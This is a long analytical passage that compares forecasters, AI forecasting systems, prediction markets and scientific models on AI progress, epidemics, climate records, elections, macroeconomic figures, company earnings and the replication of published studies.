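The tournament's participants disagreed most about the long run. Experts thought human extinction from AI was much more likely than superforecasters did, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. The institute hoped that short-term accuracy would show whom to believe, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

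One possible reason is noise. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and some view about extinction would show up as 0.15, which is at the edge of statistical significance for 169 people. That much luck is plausible with 38 questions, many of them related.

The short-term questions may also have tested the wrong skill. Most of them rewarded people for expecting little to change, and someone who always expects little to change will also give a low probability of extinction, whether or not the risk is low. The few AI questions favoured the opposite habit. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy is so far only limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are more credible. This limits Hanson's argument for track records, because a record built on one kind of question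 may not carry over to another.

More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Both groups expected about two declared international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030.

The institute has since run a separate panel on whether language models increase the risk of biological attacks. Outcomes will give little evidence of which forecasters are right on a question like that, because a decade without a catastrophe is likely under very different forecasts. Its probability is about 90% if the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and about 99% if the annual chance is 0.1%.

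### A panel that reports every month

The institute's largest project on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their forecasts in writing.

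Superforecasters and experts mostly agree on LEAP's questions. Where they differ, the experts usually expect faster progress, as they did in the 2022 tournament. Drug discovery is an exception. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts predicted that in 2040, drugs discovered with AI would make up 25% of sales of recently approved American drugs. Superforecasters predicted 45%, and the public 15%.

The survey asked experts what percentage of panelists would, in December 2030, describe AI progress as "rapid", meaning on a par with the best human minds. The average answer was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that progress would be slow, and that 23% of colleagues would still call it rapid, would have given the same answer. The institute later changed the wording.

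### Forecasting a million-dollar proof

LEAP's best-known forecast is about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In a survey that closed on 15 September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another.

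The median expert said 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. All the groups gave similar answers. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Individual experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. They also pointed to AI's success at the Mathematical Olympiad. People with low forecasts tended to dismiss company announcements. They argued that these problems need new concepts, which systems trained on existing mathematics can't invent, and that one solution in 25 years is a low base rate. One expert quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very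 far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

On 8 September 2026, a week short of a year after the survey closed, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether their solutions always stay smooth. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that they don't, because the speed of the flow can become infinite at a point. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* puts the computing cost at several million dollars.

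The second proof took only ten weeks more. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had used an AI tool to settle a 160-year-old problem, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

The median forecasts of AI capabilities were much too low. A single surprise can't refute a 10% forecast, but this one followed the Olympiad miss, and both errors were in the same direction. Despite their track records, the superforecasters did no better than the experts or even the public.

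Some of the most useful evidence came from a narrow area of mathematics. Both Alpöge's earlier work on fluid equations and OpenAI's proof relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been developing in Spain since about 2021. By 2023 they had used it to produce infinite speeds in a version of the simpler equations for fluids without friction. A forecaster who knew this would have had a better reason for optimism than Hassabis's word, and little reason to rely on the base rate. This is easier to see in hindsight, though, and the Clay institute's president had ample expertise.

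### How the question will resolve

The 2027 question may still resolve as "no". LEAP's criteria require "credible reports" from the Clay institute by the deadline that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution. If people found the proof with AI's help, a majority of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced the result without it.

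The Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider a solution for the prize until a suitable outlet has published it, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if a journal had published the Navier-Stokes proof on the day of the announcement, the two years would run until September 2028. LEAP's criteria don't mention the prize, so a statement short of an award could be enough. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, said the Riemann announcement had "enormous historic significance". But it also said that mathematicians still had to reach a "rigorous human understanding" of the proof, and it defended an "unhurried" evaluation. LEAP's organisers would have to judge whether this counts as a credible report that AI has found a solution.

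Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP paper, had noticed the two-year rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027 because of the rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He says finding a detail like this is "super satisfying" because it justifies a more extreme forecast and improves his Brier score.

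If the 2027 question resolves as "no", Mayland's 2% will earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, and the median expert's 10% will earn 0.01. If it resolves as "yes", the scores will be 0.96 and 0.81. With a "no", the best scores will go to forecasters who gave almost no chance to something that AI had in substance done more than a year before the deadline. Mayland's forecast was a good answer to the question as he read it, but a minister who took it as an estimate of AI's mathematical ability would have been badly misled.

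The 2030 question will be a better test, because by then two years will probably have passed since publication. It could still fail as a test, since the prize for the one earlier solution was awarded more than seven years after publication. Mayland's forecast of 40% was also about twice the median, partly because he took Hassabis seriously.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems were also learning to forecast during this period. Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

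In July 2026, Alexander declared in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI had caught up. He had met the founder of a forecasting start-up who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Stories like this are weak evidence, because people whose systems lose money are less likely to talk about it.

Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gave better evidence. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and so was the accuracy of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the market questions, which often concern one-off events and need more judgement, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters'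 median forecast for the first time.

The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in July 2024, so they and the AI models in this comparison answered different questions. The institute therefore has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### The copying objection

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In a reply to the institute, Good Judgment said that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given. A system could do well on the market questions by copying the crowd it is supposed to compete with.

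In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analyzed 423,396 forecasts. On market questions, ForecastBench's adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus the squared error of the market price on the due date, so a negative score means beating the market. On 57 questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, for an adjusted score of −0.017. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.022. Of the 527 entries with enough questions, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after correcting for multiple tests.

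The figure of 442 is a little unfair to entrants. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price they had seen, but the adjusted scores use the price on the due date, which reflected ten more days of news. An entrant who copied the displayed price would look worse than the market for that reason alone. The fairer comparison is with the score such a copier would get on the public leaderboard, which Dominus also calculates.

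| Forecaster | Score on market questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the displayed price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than the copier. When the baseline models adjusted the market price, they typically made it less accurate. The objection therefore holds for most AI systems, in the sense that their market scores show no skill beyond copying the price.

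The objection that AI systems copy market prices is much weaker against the best systems. About half of the market questions had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would give a similar number, so forecasts close to the prices don't prove copying. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that 36% seemed "about right". Parity on these questions means that Cassi's system and the superforecasters improved on the market's forecasts by similar amounts. The superforecasters' error was about 17% lower than the market's.

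### Bots against professionals

Each season, Metaculus compares the combined forecast of ten professional forecasters with that of the ten best bots. It hides the professionals' answers from the bots until the comparison is over, which makes copying harder, although bots can presumably still find market prices on other sites.

The bots' score on a yes-or-no question is 100 ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the professionals gave it. If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 70%, and it happens, the bots score about −15. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the averages so far.

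| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots made no visible progress for a year and then nearly caught up with the professionals. The summer difference was far from significant (p = 0.935), but the p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the professionals could have a modest lead. In the spring, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

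Individual professionals have kept more of their lead. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Combining more bots didn't help beyond a point. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in the summer, much worse than a team of the best ten bots. This fits the Good Judgment Project's finding that a small elite crowd beats a large ordinary one.

Some forecasters have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that they are now close. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. (De Neufville works with a company that builds one of these systems.)

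### What is left of the communities' advantage

Forecasting communities base their claim to beat experts largely on method. AI systems can now forecast about as accurately as the best people, and on far more questions. ForecastBench has scored some AI systems on more than 3,000 market questions, compared with 57 for the superforecasters. If this continues, a health agency that wants a probability can run the software itself and have its epidemiologists check the reasoning, instead of choosing between them and a forecasting platform.

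Forecasting communities would still supply useful information to forecasting software. The baseline models on ForecastBench did little better than always answering 50% unless they were given a market price. Those models had no search tools, and better systems depend less on prices, but nobody has shown how well the better systems would forecast if people stopped trading and posting forecasts.

Neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus tournaments include domain experts as a separate group. Most of their questions are also short-term, and many are about business or politics, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. An AI system that matches superforecasters on these questions may not match virologists on questions about viruses. The best reason to think it might is that superforecasters and experts tied in the 2022 tournament, where a straight-line extrapolation also did as well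 as either group.

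## Crowds and markets against scientific models, polls and professional forecasts

Scientific models are usually harder to beat than a straight-line extrapolation, because they use more data and their builders have corrected them against years of results. Official weather forecasts and polling averages are public, so a crowd or market in these fields is mainly useful if it improves on them.

### COVID-19 and influenza

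From October 2020 to March 2021, teams of modellers sent weekly forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths to the German and Polish Forecast Hub, which combined them. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, entered two simple models of their own and a rival forecast made by people. The participants looked at a chart of recent numbers on a website and set a range for each of the next four weeks.

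They used the weighted interval score, which penalises both wide ranges and misses, so lower scores are better. For a range with a stated 50% chance of containing the outcome, the penalty is a quarter of the range's width plus the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. If 17,000 people test positive in a week, a 50% range of 10,000 to 14,000 gets a penalty of 1,000 + 3,000 = 4,000, while a 50% range of 8,000 to 16,000 gets 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000. The full score combines the penalties for many ranges with different stated probabilities.

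The table shows scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the score of the other teams' models combined.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Model that assumes the current rate of spread will continue | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that predicts deaths from reported cases | – | 1.22 |
| Other teams' models, combined | 1 | 1 |

The crowd did 11% better than the combined models on cases and 26% worse on deaths. In early November 2020, Germany announced a partial lockdown and then tightened its criteria for testing. Cases stopped rising and all the forecasts were too high, but the crowd adjusted fastest. People could read about the lockdown in the news, while it could affect the forecasts of a model fitted to past case numbers only once those numbers changed.

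Much of the information useful for forecasting deaths was already in the case data. Most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks have already tested positive, so a model can estimate what share of recently infected people will die and how long after testing. Bosse and colleagues suggest that people struggle to judge this relationship by intuition.

The crowd was also badly overconfident about cases. Its 90% ranges contained the outcome only 55% of the time for forecasts two weeks ahead and 38% for four weeks ahead. Widening the ranges by a formula would probably have improved its score.

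Bosse and colleagues recruited participants mostly at a centre for epidemic modelling in London. Of the 32 participants, 17 called themselves experts, and a typical forecast combined the answers of six people. The result is therefore better evidence that modellers know things that their models don't include than that amateurs can forecast well without models.

The crowd was also compared with few models, five on average. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covers the Hub's first ten weeks, reports that combined forecasts did well but did not clearly beat single models. In the United States, where many more teams took part, Estee Cramer and colleagues found that a combined forecast of deaths was more consistently accurate than individual models. A crowd would presumably have found it harder to compete with the combined forecast there.

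The evidence from other diseases is mixed. Bosse and colleagues cite earlier work in which people beat computer models in two American flu seasons between 2014 and 2016, but did slightly worse on chikungunya. That mosquito-borne virus was then new to the region, so people lacked experience with it and models lacked data.

In the 2000s, the University of Iowa ran a pilot market in which health workers traded on flu levels in the state. Its organisers reported accurate predictions two to four weeks ahead. The traders could use what they saw in their own clinics. Most people who bet on disease on the open exchanges have no such information, which may be why Dudley and Magdaleno found those markets less accurate than basic statistical forecasts.

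### The hottest year on record

At the start of June 2026, traders and Hausfather, a leading climate scientist, seemed to agree on the chance that 2026 would be the warmest year on record. Scientific American reported it as 34% on Polymarket, 32% on Kalshi and 28% in Hausfather's projection.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the two figures refer to different datasets. Hausfather's was for Copernicus data, while Kalshi's contract settles on NASA's, according to the rules quoted in ClearMarket's *Will 2026 be the hottest year on record?* In July, Hausfather put the chance of a record at about two in three for NASA's data and two in ten for Copernicus's. If the gap was similar in June, a trader who fully agreed with Hausfather would have paid much more than 32 cents.

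By mid-August, both prices had roughly doubled, bringing them close to Hausfather's July figure for NASA. Traders may have learned from Hausfather, or he and the traders may have used the same El Niño forecasts. In Skeptical Science's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026), Hausfather attributes the rise in his own odds to those forecasts. The year had not been unexpectedly hot so far. It averaged 1.39°C above pre-industrial levels from January to June, slightly below the 1.41°C from January to March.

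Traders in a market like this can easily copy a scientist's forecast. Octagon AI's *Will 2026 be the hottest year ever?*, a commercial analysis of the contract, cites Hausfather's articles. If traders adopt a scientist's number, the price will score about as well as the scientist, but the traders would have no forecast if the scientist stopped publishing. It is therefore hard to tell from close agreement whether a market has any skill of its own, and cases where the two disagree are more informative.

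Forecasts for 2027 differed more. In August, Interactive Brokers (2026) listed a price of 48 cents on ForecastEx for 2027 being the warmest year. Berkeley Earth already expected 2027 to set a record, according to The Straits Times, and by November Hausfather put the chance at 96%. The August traders had three months' less news than Hausfather, but 48 cents still looks low.

Scientists' estimates of the chance of a record in 2026 agreed closely when they were forecasting the same dataset. On 6 November, Copernicus gave about a 20% chance that 2026 would match or pass the record in its data, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026), close to Hausfather's estimate for the same data three days earlier. On 19 November, Rohde (2026) reported in *October 2026 Temperature Update* that the chance was still about 97% in Berkeley Earth's data.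 Contracts based on these two datasets would probably have opposite outcomes, though both groups found that October 2026 was the warmest October on record.

### Tomorrow's temperature

Kalshi's daily contracts on city temperatures make it easier to study whether market prices lead or follow public forecasts. Crosier compared the two hour by hour using the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones. The market beat the National Blend of Models in six of the seven cities. It was ahead by the end of its first hour of trading and stayed ahead into the day being forecast.

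From one update to the next, the National Blend moved four times as far towards the market's forecast as the market moved towards the Blend. Crosier concludes that the official forecast slowly incorporates information that traders have already made public.

This is good evidence that traders do more than copy the Blend. But the Blend combines other models, and traders can check those models and the latest thermometer readings before the Blend next updates, so they may be copying its inputs. A harder test would compare the market price with the best statistical combination of all the information public at that hour. If the market were still more accurate, its advantage would come from judgement as well as speed.

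### Election markets and polls

The University of Iowa opened the oldest modern election market, the Iowa Electronic Markets, in 1988. The market caps each person's investment at $500. One of its contracts pays in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote, so a contract on a candidate who gets 44% pays 44 cents. The market's organisers found that its prices had about half the error of polls taken on the same day, and this became a standard example of the wisdom of markets.

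Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accepted the numbers but objected to comparing market prices with raw polls. A poll in May measures how people would vote in May, while a price in May is a forecast for November. Past elections show that early leads tend to shrink, so the fair comparison is between market prices and forecasts based on polls.

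They made such forecasts with the equation

V = α + βP,

where P is the governing party's lead over 50% in the latest poll and V is its expected lead over 50% in the election. They estimated α and β separately for each of the last 200 days of a campaign, using only earlier elections. At the start of that period β was below 0.4, and by the end it was about 0.8. If α is zero and β is 0.4, a party with 60% in the polls should expect 54% of the vote.

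The table shows the average error over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

| Forecast of the vote share | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Latest poll, taken at face value | 4.46 |
| Market price | 2.41 |
| Projection from the latest poll | 2.13 |
| Average of a week's projections | 1.7 |

The market's large advantage over raw polls became a small disadvantage once Erikson and Wlezien adjusted the polls. When they also adjusted the market's prices, the polls still came out ahead on 64% of days.

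The market did much worse at predicting who would win. For contracts that pay a dollar if a candidate gets the most votes, projections from polls were closer to the outcome than market prices on 87% of days. More than 90 days before an election, prices stayed near 50 cents however lopsided the polls were. In 1996, for example, Bill Clinton's lead over Bob Dole made his victory almost certain by historical standards, but traders kept giving Dole a substantial chance. Le found the same tendency on Kalshi almost thirty years later, with political prices much too close to 50%.

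This evidence is weaker than it looks, because its hundreds of daily prices come from only four or five elections. Results from other years also differ. Once analysts had corrected Intrade prices and polls for their usual biases, the prices were more accurate in the 2008 races, especially early in the campaign.

On the eve of the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket gave Donald Trump about a 55% chance of winning and Kalshi 52%, while a New York Times poll had Kamala Harris narrowly ahead. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* treats Trump's victory as a success for the markets. This again compares the markets with a raw poll, and a forecast of 55% is barely different from a coin toss.

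Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* shows how little one election result should change anyone's mind about which forecast was right. Alexander says the real-money markets gave Trump about a 60% chance of winning, while Metaculus and Nate Silver gave him 50%. Alexander had been 90% confident that Metaculus was right. Trump's victory was 1.2 times as likely if the markets were right, so the odds in favour of Metaculus fall from 9:1 to 7.5:1, and Alexander's confidence falls to 88%.

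*Prediction Markets?*, by Clinton and Huang, examines more than 2,500 political contracts from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Prices pointed to the right outcome in 93% of markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*. The exchanges didn't all list the same contracts, so part of this gap may come from harder questions. But prices for identical contracts also differed between exchanges, so at least one of them had to be wrong. PredictIt was the most accurate despite having the lowest limits on stakes, which counts against the idea that more money makes prices more accurate.

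### Inflation and interest rates

Inflation and unemployment are good subjects for a comparison because economists have published forecasts of them for decades. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compared Kalshi's prices with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of professional forecasters taken shortly before each official release. The errors below are average misses, in percentage points, on the day of the release. The Kalshi figures use the median outcome implied by its prices.

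| | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Inflation without food and energy | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.107 |

Kalshi was slightly better on consumer prices and about the same on the other two. Official inflation figures have one decimal place, so a difference of 0.018 points is like being a tenth of a point closer on about one release in six.

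Kalshi's advantage is also only weakly significant. Diercks and colleagues compared three versions of its forecast (mean, median and mode) on three variables, using two measures of error. Of these 18 comparisons, three favoured Kalshi at the 10% significance level, when luck alone would produce about two. All three were for consumer prices, which makes a real advantage more plausible, but they are not independent because they use the same data. Traders could also look up the economists' forecasts and trade until the day of the release.

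The study found that, on the day before each meeting, Kalshi correctly predicted every Federal Reserve interest-rate decision. By then the decision is usually obvious. Kalshi's advantage over the older futures market came from one meeting, in September 2024, when investors were unsure whether the cut would be a quarter or half a point. Kalshi's traders correctly leaned towards half a point. About 150 days ahead, when forecasting is much harder, Kalshi's error was very similar to that of professionals surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

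Kalshi's main advantage is that its prices show uncertainty and update continuously. In July 2025, a contract that would pay if the top of the Federal Reserve's target range was above 4% after its December meeting cost 40 cents, and the contract for above 4.25% cost 22 cents. The difference implies an 18% chance that the top of the range would be exactly 4.25%. Repeating this subtraction across all thresholds gives a full set of probabilities, which can change within minutes of a speech. The New York survey comes out about every six weeks, and the Bloomberg consensus gives only a single number.

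Diercks and colleagues found these probabilities fairly well calibrated, though they somewhat overstated the risk of high inflation and unemployment. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* supports this view of what the market adds, reporting that Kalshi's average inflation forecast stayed broadly in line with a Reuters poll of economists and that inflation news most clearly affected the perceived risk of high inflation. No such market existed for economic growth before Kalshi's, so its prices give central banks information that surveys provide only a few times a year.

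### Company earnings

In September 2025, Polymarket began listing contracts on whether large companies' quarterly earnings would beat the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. In *Financial Prediction Markets*, Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied the first two months of these contracts, counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction that the company would beat the average. One day before the announcement, these predictions were right 77% of the time (78% in Gómez-Cram's own article), compared with 62% for analysts.

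The comparison is weak because companies beat the analysts' average 74% of the time, so always answering "beat" would have come within 3 percentage points of the market's accuracy.

| Time before the announcement | Market correct | Always answering "beat" |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 68% | 74% |
| 5 days | 74% | 74% |
| 3 days | 76% | 73% |
| 1 day | 77% | 73% |

(The figures for "beat" vary slightly because of rounding and because not every contract had a price on every day.)

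On the last day, the market and the rule differed only on the roughly 53 companies that traders expected to miss. The traders were right about around 32 of them and wrong about 21, a margin that could easily be luck. A week ahead, when a forecast would be more useful to an investor, the simple rule did better.

The analysts' 62% is an indirect measure, because they never said whether a company would beat their average forecast. Gómez-Cram and colleagues inferred a prediction from whether analysts raised or lowered their forecasts after the contract opened. Analysts also have a reason to forecast low, because companies like to announce that they beat expectations. Traders could profit from this habit without knowing more than the analysts about the companies' business.

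Prices did respond faster than analysts' forecasts. At 9:02 one morning in October 2025, the contract on Tesla cost 44 cents. Tesla had just reported more car deliveries than analysts expected, and by 9:53 the price was 80 cents. Analysts raised their forecasts later. Tesla then missed the target, so the quick reaction moved the price in the wrong direction. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found borderline evidence that markets tend to overreact in the last three days before an announcement.

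### What a second forecast adds

A health ministry or a bank doesn't have to choose between a crowd and a model, since it can average them. How much this helps depends on how similar their mistakes are. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

√((1 + r)/2).

If traders copy the model, the correlation between the two forecasts' errors (r) is 1, and averaging the forecasts is no better than using either one. Averaging reduces the typical error by 13% if r is 0.5, and by 29% if the errors are unrelated. So when a market and a scientific model score equally well, we can't tell from their scores whether the market is worthless or very useful.

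Adding a less accurate forecast to a combined one can still improve it if the two make different mistakes. Bosse and colleagues' model of deaths from reported cases scored 22% worse than the other teams' combined forecast, but including it would have made that forecast more accurate. Including the crowd's forecast of deaths would not have. For cases, adding the crowd and the model of continued spread improved the combined forecast by about 10% at two weeks, but only made it as accurate as the crowd alone.

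The earnings study gives better evidence that analysts and prediction market traders each knew something the other didn't. Gómez-Cram and colleagues tested how well earnings surprises explained the movement of a company's shares on the day of the announcement. Surprises relative to the analysts' forecasts explained 3.6% of the variation, surprises relative to the prediction market price explained 4.0%, and the two together explained 5.8%. If traders had only copied the analysts, the two together would have explained no more than either did alone. The percentages are small, but share prices are hard to explain even with hindsight.

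Markets seem to add the most information where no good public forecast exists yet. Americans bet heavily on presidential elections long before scientific polling began in the 1930s. *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) found that betting prices predicted results far better before polling than after it. Before polls, bettors had to infer voters' views from whatever evidence they could find, and their prices were some of the best information available. That work lost much of its value once anyone could read a poll.

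Where good models exist, people are most useful for spotting changes that are not yet in the data, such as Germany's lockdown. One way to use this is to let people forecast only the part that needs judgement. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes a trial in the summer of 2021 in which participants could predict how many others each infected person would infect, and a model turned this into numbers of cases and deaths. The resulting forecasts were about as accurate as direct human forecasts for cases but less accurate for deaths, where the model should have helped most by doing the arithmetic that people find hard.

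## Predicting which published findings replicate

Crowd forecasts can be compared directly with the numbers from epidemic models and polls, but most journal articles don't give odds. To compare markets with articles, someone has to turn an article's claim into a question, usually whether a replication will find a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

### From a published study to a payout

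*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical replication market. A team at the University of Hong Kong chose 28 classic experiments in social psychology and decision making, mainly for their influence; half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations. For most papers, the contract concerned one main result. It paid out if the replication found an effect in the same direction with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than one time in 20. Each replication was to have enough participants for at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

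The organisers recruited forecasters through academic mailing lists and social media, and excluded anyone working on the replications. Forecasters received the original papers and the replication plans. In a survey, they first estimated the probability that each finding would replicate, and then they had two weeks to trade with $50 from the organisers. Between 37 and 56 people traded on each finding. Students then ran the replications, and the organisers paid the traders in gift cards according to the results.

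Other replication markets work in much the same way, usually with Hanson's automated market maker because so few people trade. Traders can't lose their own money, so these markets provide little evidence for or against Hanson's claim that losses drive out careless bettors. They mainly test how well prices combine what academics already believe.

### The first 103 findings

In 2015, Anna Dreber, an economist in Stockholm, and her colleagues published one of the first studies of prediction markets on replication, using papers from three leading psychology journals. Colin Camerer and colleagues followed in 2016 with experiments from two top economics journals. Another market covered Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*, then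 tested 21 experiments from those two journals. *Predicting replicability*, which pools these studies, counts a market price of 50 cents or more as a prediction that the finding will replicate.

| Source of the findings | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals (2015) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics journals (2016) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
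| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

In economics, the market did no better than someone who predicted that every finding would replicate. It did best on papers from *Nature* and *Science*, perhaps partly because those replications had larger samples. They had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original, so fewer true findings would have failed to replicate by chance, which no trader could predict.

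The traders were too optimistic. The average price was 63 cents, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Low prices were therefore more reliable than high ones: 28 of the 31 findings priced below 50 cents failed to replicate, while 47 of the 72 priced higher replicated. Ignoring everything priced below 50 cents would have raised the replication rate from 49% to 65%, but would have excluded 3 findings that replicated.

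That is useful, but a reader could have done about as well without a market, using only the original p-values. In the same analysis, findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the others 28%. These percentages imply that 34 of 46 findings in the first group replicated, and 16 of 57 in the second. A reader who predicted success for every finding in the first group and failure for the rest would have been right 75 times, as often as the market. The threshold came from an earlier proposal about statistical standards, so nobody had tuned it to these data.

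Prices correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58) than the p-value rule did (0.46), so they did contain some extra information. But the traders could read the p-values too, and much of their accuracy may have come from them.

The market's lead over the survey was also small. The two disagreed on 11 findings, and the market was right about 9 of them. Luck would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. The market had a significantly smaller average error (0.384 against 0.423), mostly because its prices were further from 50%. But counting each survey answer as a yes or no vote reduced the survey's error to 0.39. As in the Good Judgment Project, better aggregation removed most of the market's lead.

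Two weeks of trading added little. About 65% of the improvement in the prices' accuracy came in the first hour, which suggests that traders mostly acted on opinions they had formed while reading the papers for the survey.

### Letting prices decide what to replicate

Funders can't pay to replicate every study, so cheap forecasts could help them choose which ones to replicate. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tried this in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, with 162 social scientists and 41 online experiments from the journal PNAS. They announced in advance that they would replicate the 12 experiments with the highest market prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the other 17.

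The random choice gave traders a reason to bet on experiments they expected to finish in the middle of the list. Without it, contracts on experiments that finished there could never pay out, and traders would have bet only on those they expected to finish near the top or bottom. The organisers also scaled up payouts to offset the chance that an experiment would not be selected. Each of the 17 experiments in the middle had a 2-in-17 chance of selection, which means multiplying the payout by 8.5.

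Ten of the top 12 replicated, as did four of the bottom 12. If the top group counts as predicted successes and the bottom group as predicted failures, 18 of the market's 24 predictions were correct. This is about as accurate as the earlier markets, although the test mostly left out the middle of the list, where forecasting is hardest.

Replicating the findings with the lowest prices would probably expose the most errors. But a funder that wants to learn as much as possible should choose important findings with prices near 50 cents, because a replication is most informative when its outcome is uncertain.

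### Classic experiments and pandemic preprints

Later studies have mostly found weaker results. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' market on 28 classic experiments, the average price implied that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. The market and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly, 2 more than someone who always predicted success. Prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69. The correlation was 0.08 for the first batch of 12 experiments and 0.56 for the second batch of 16, but with so few experiments the difference could be luck.

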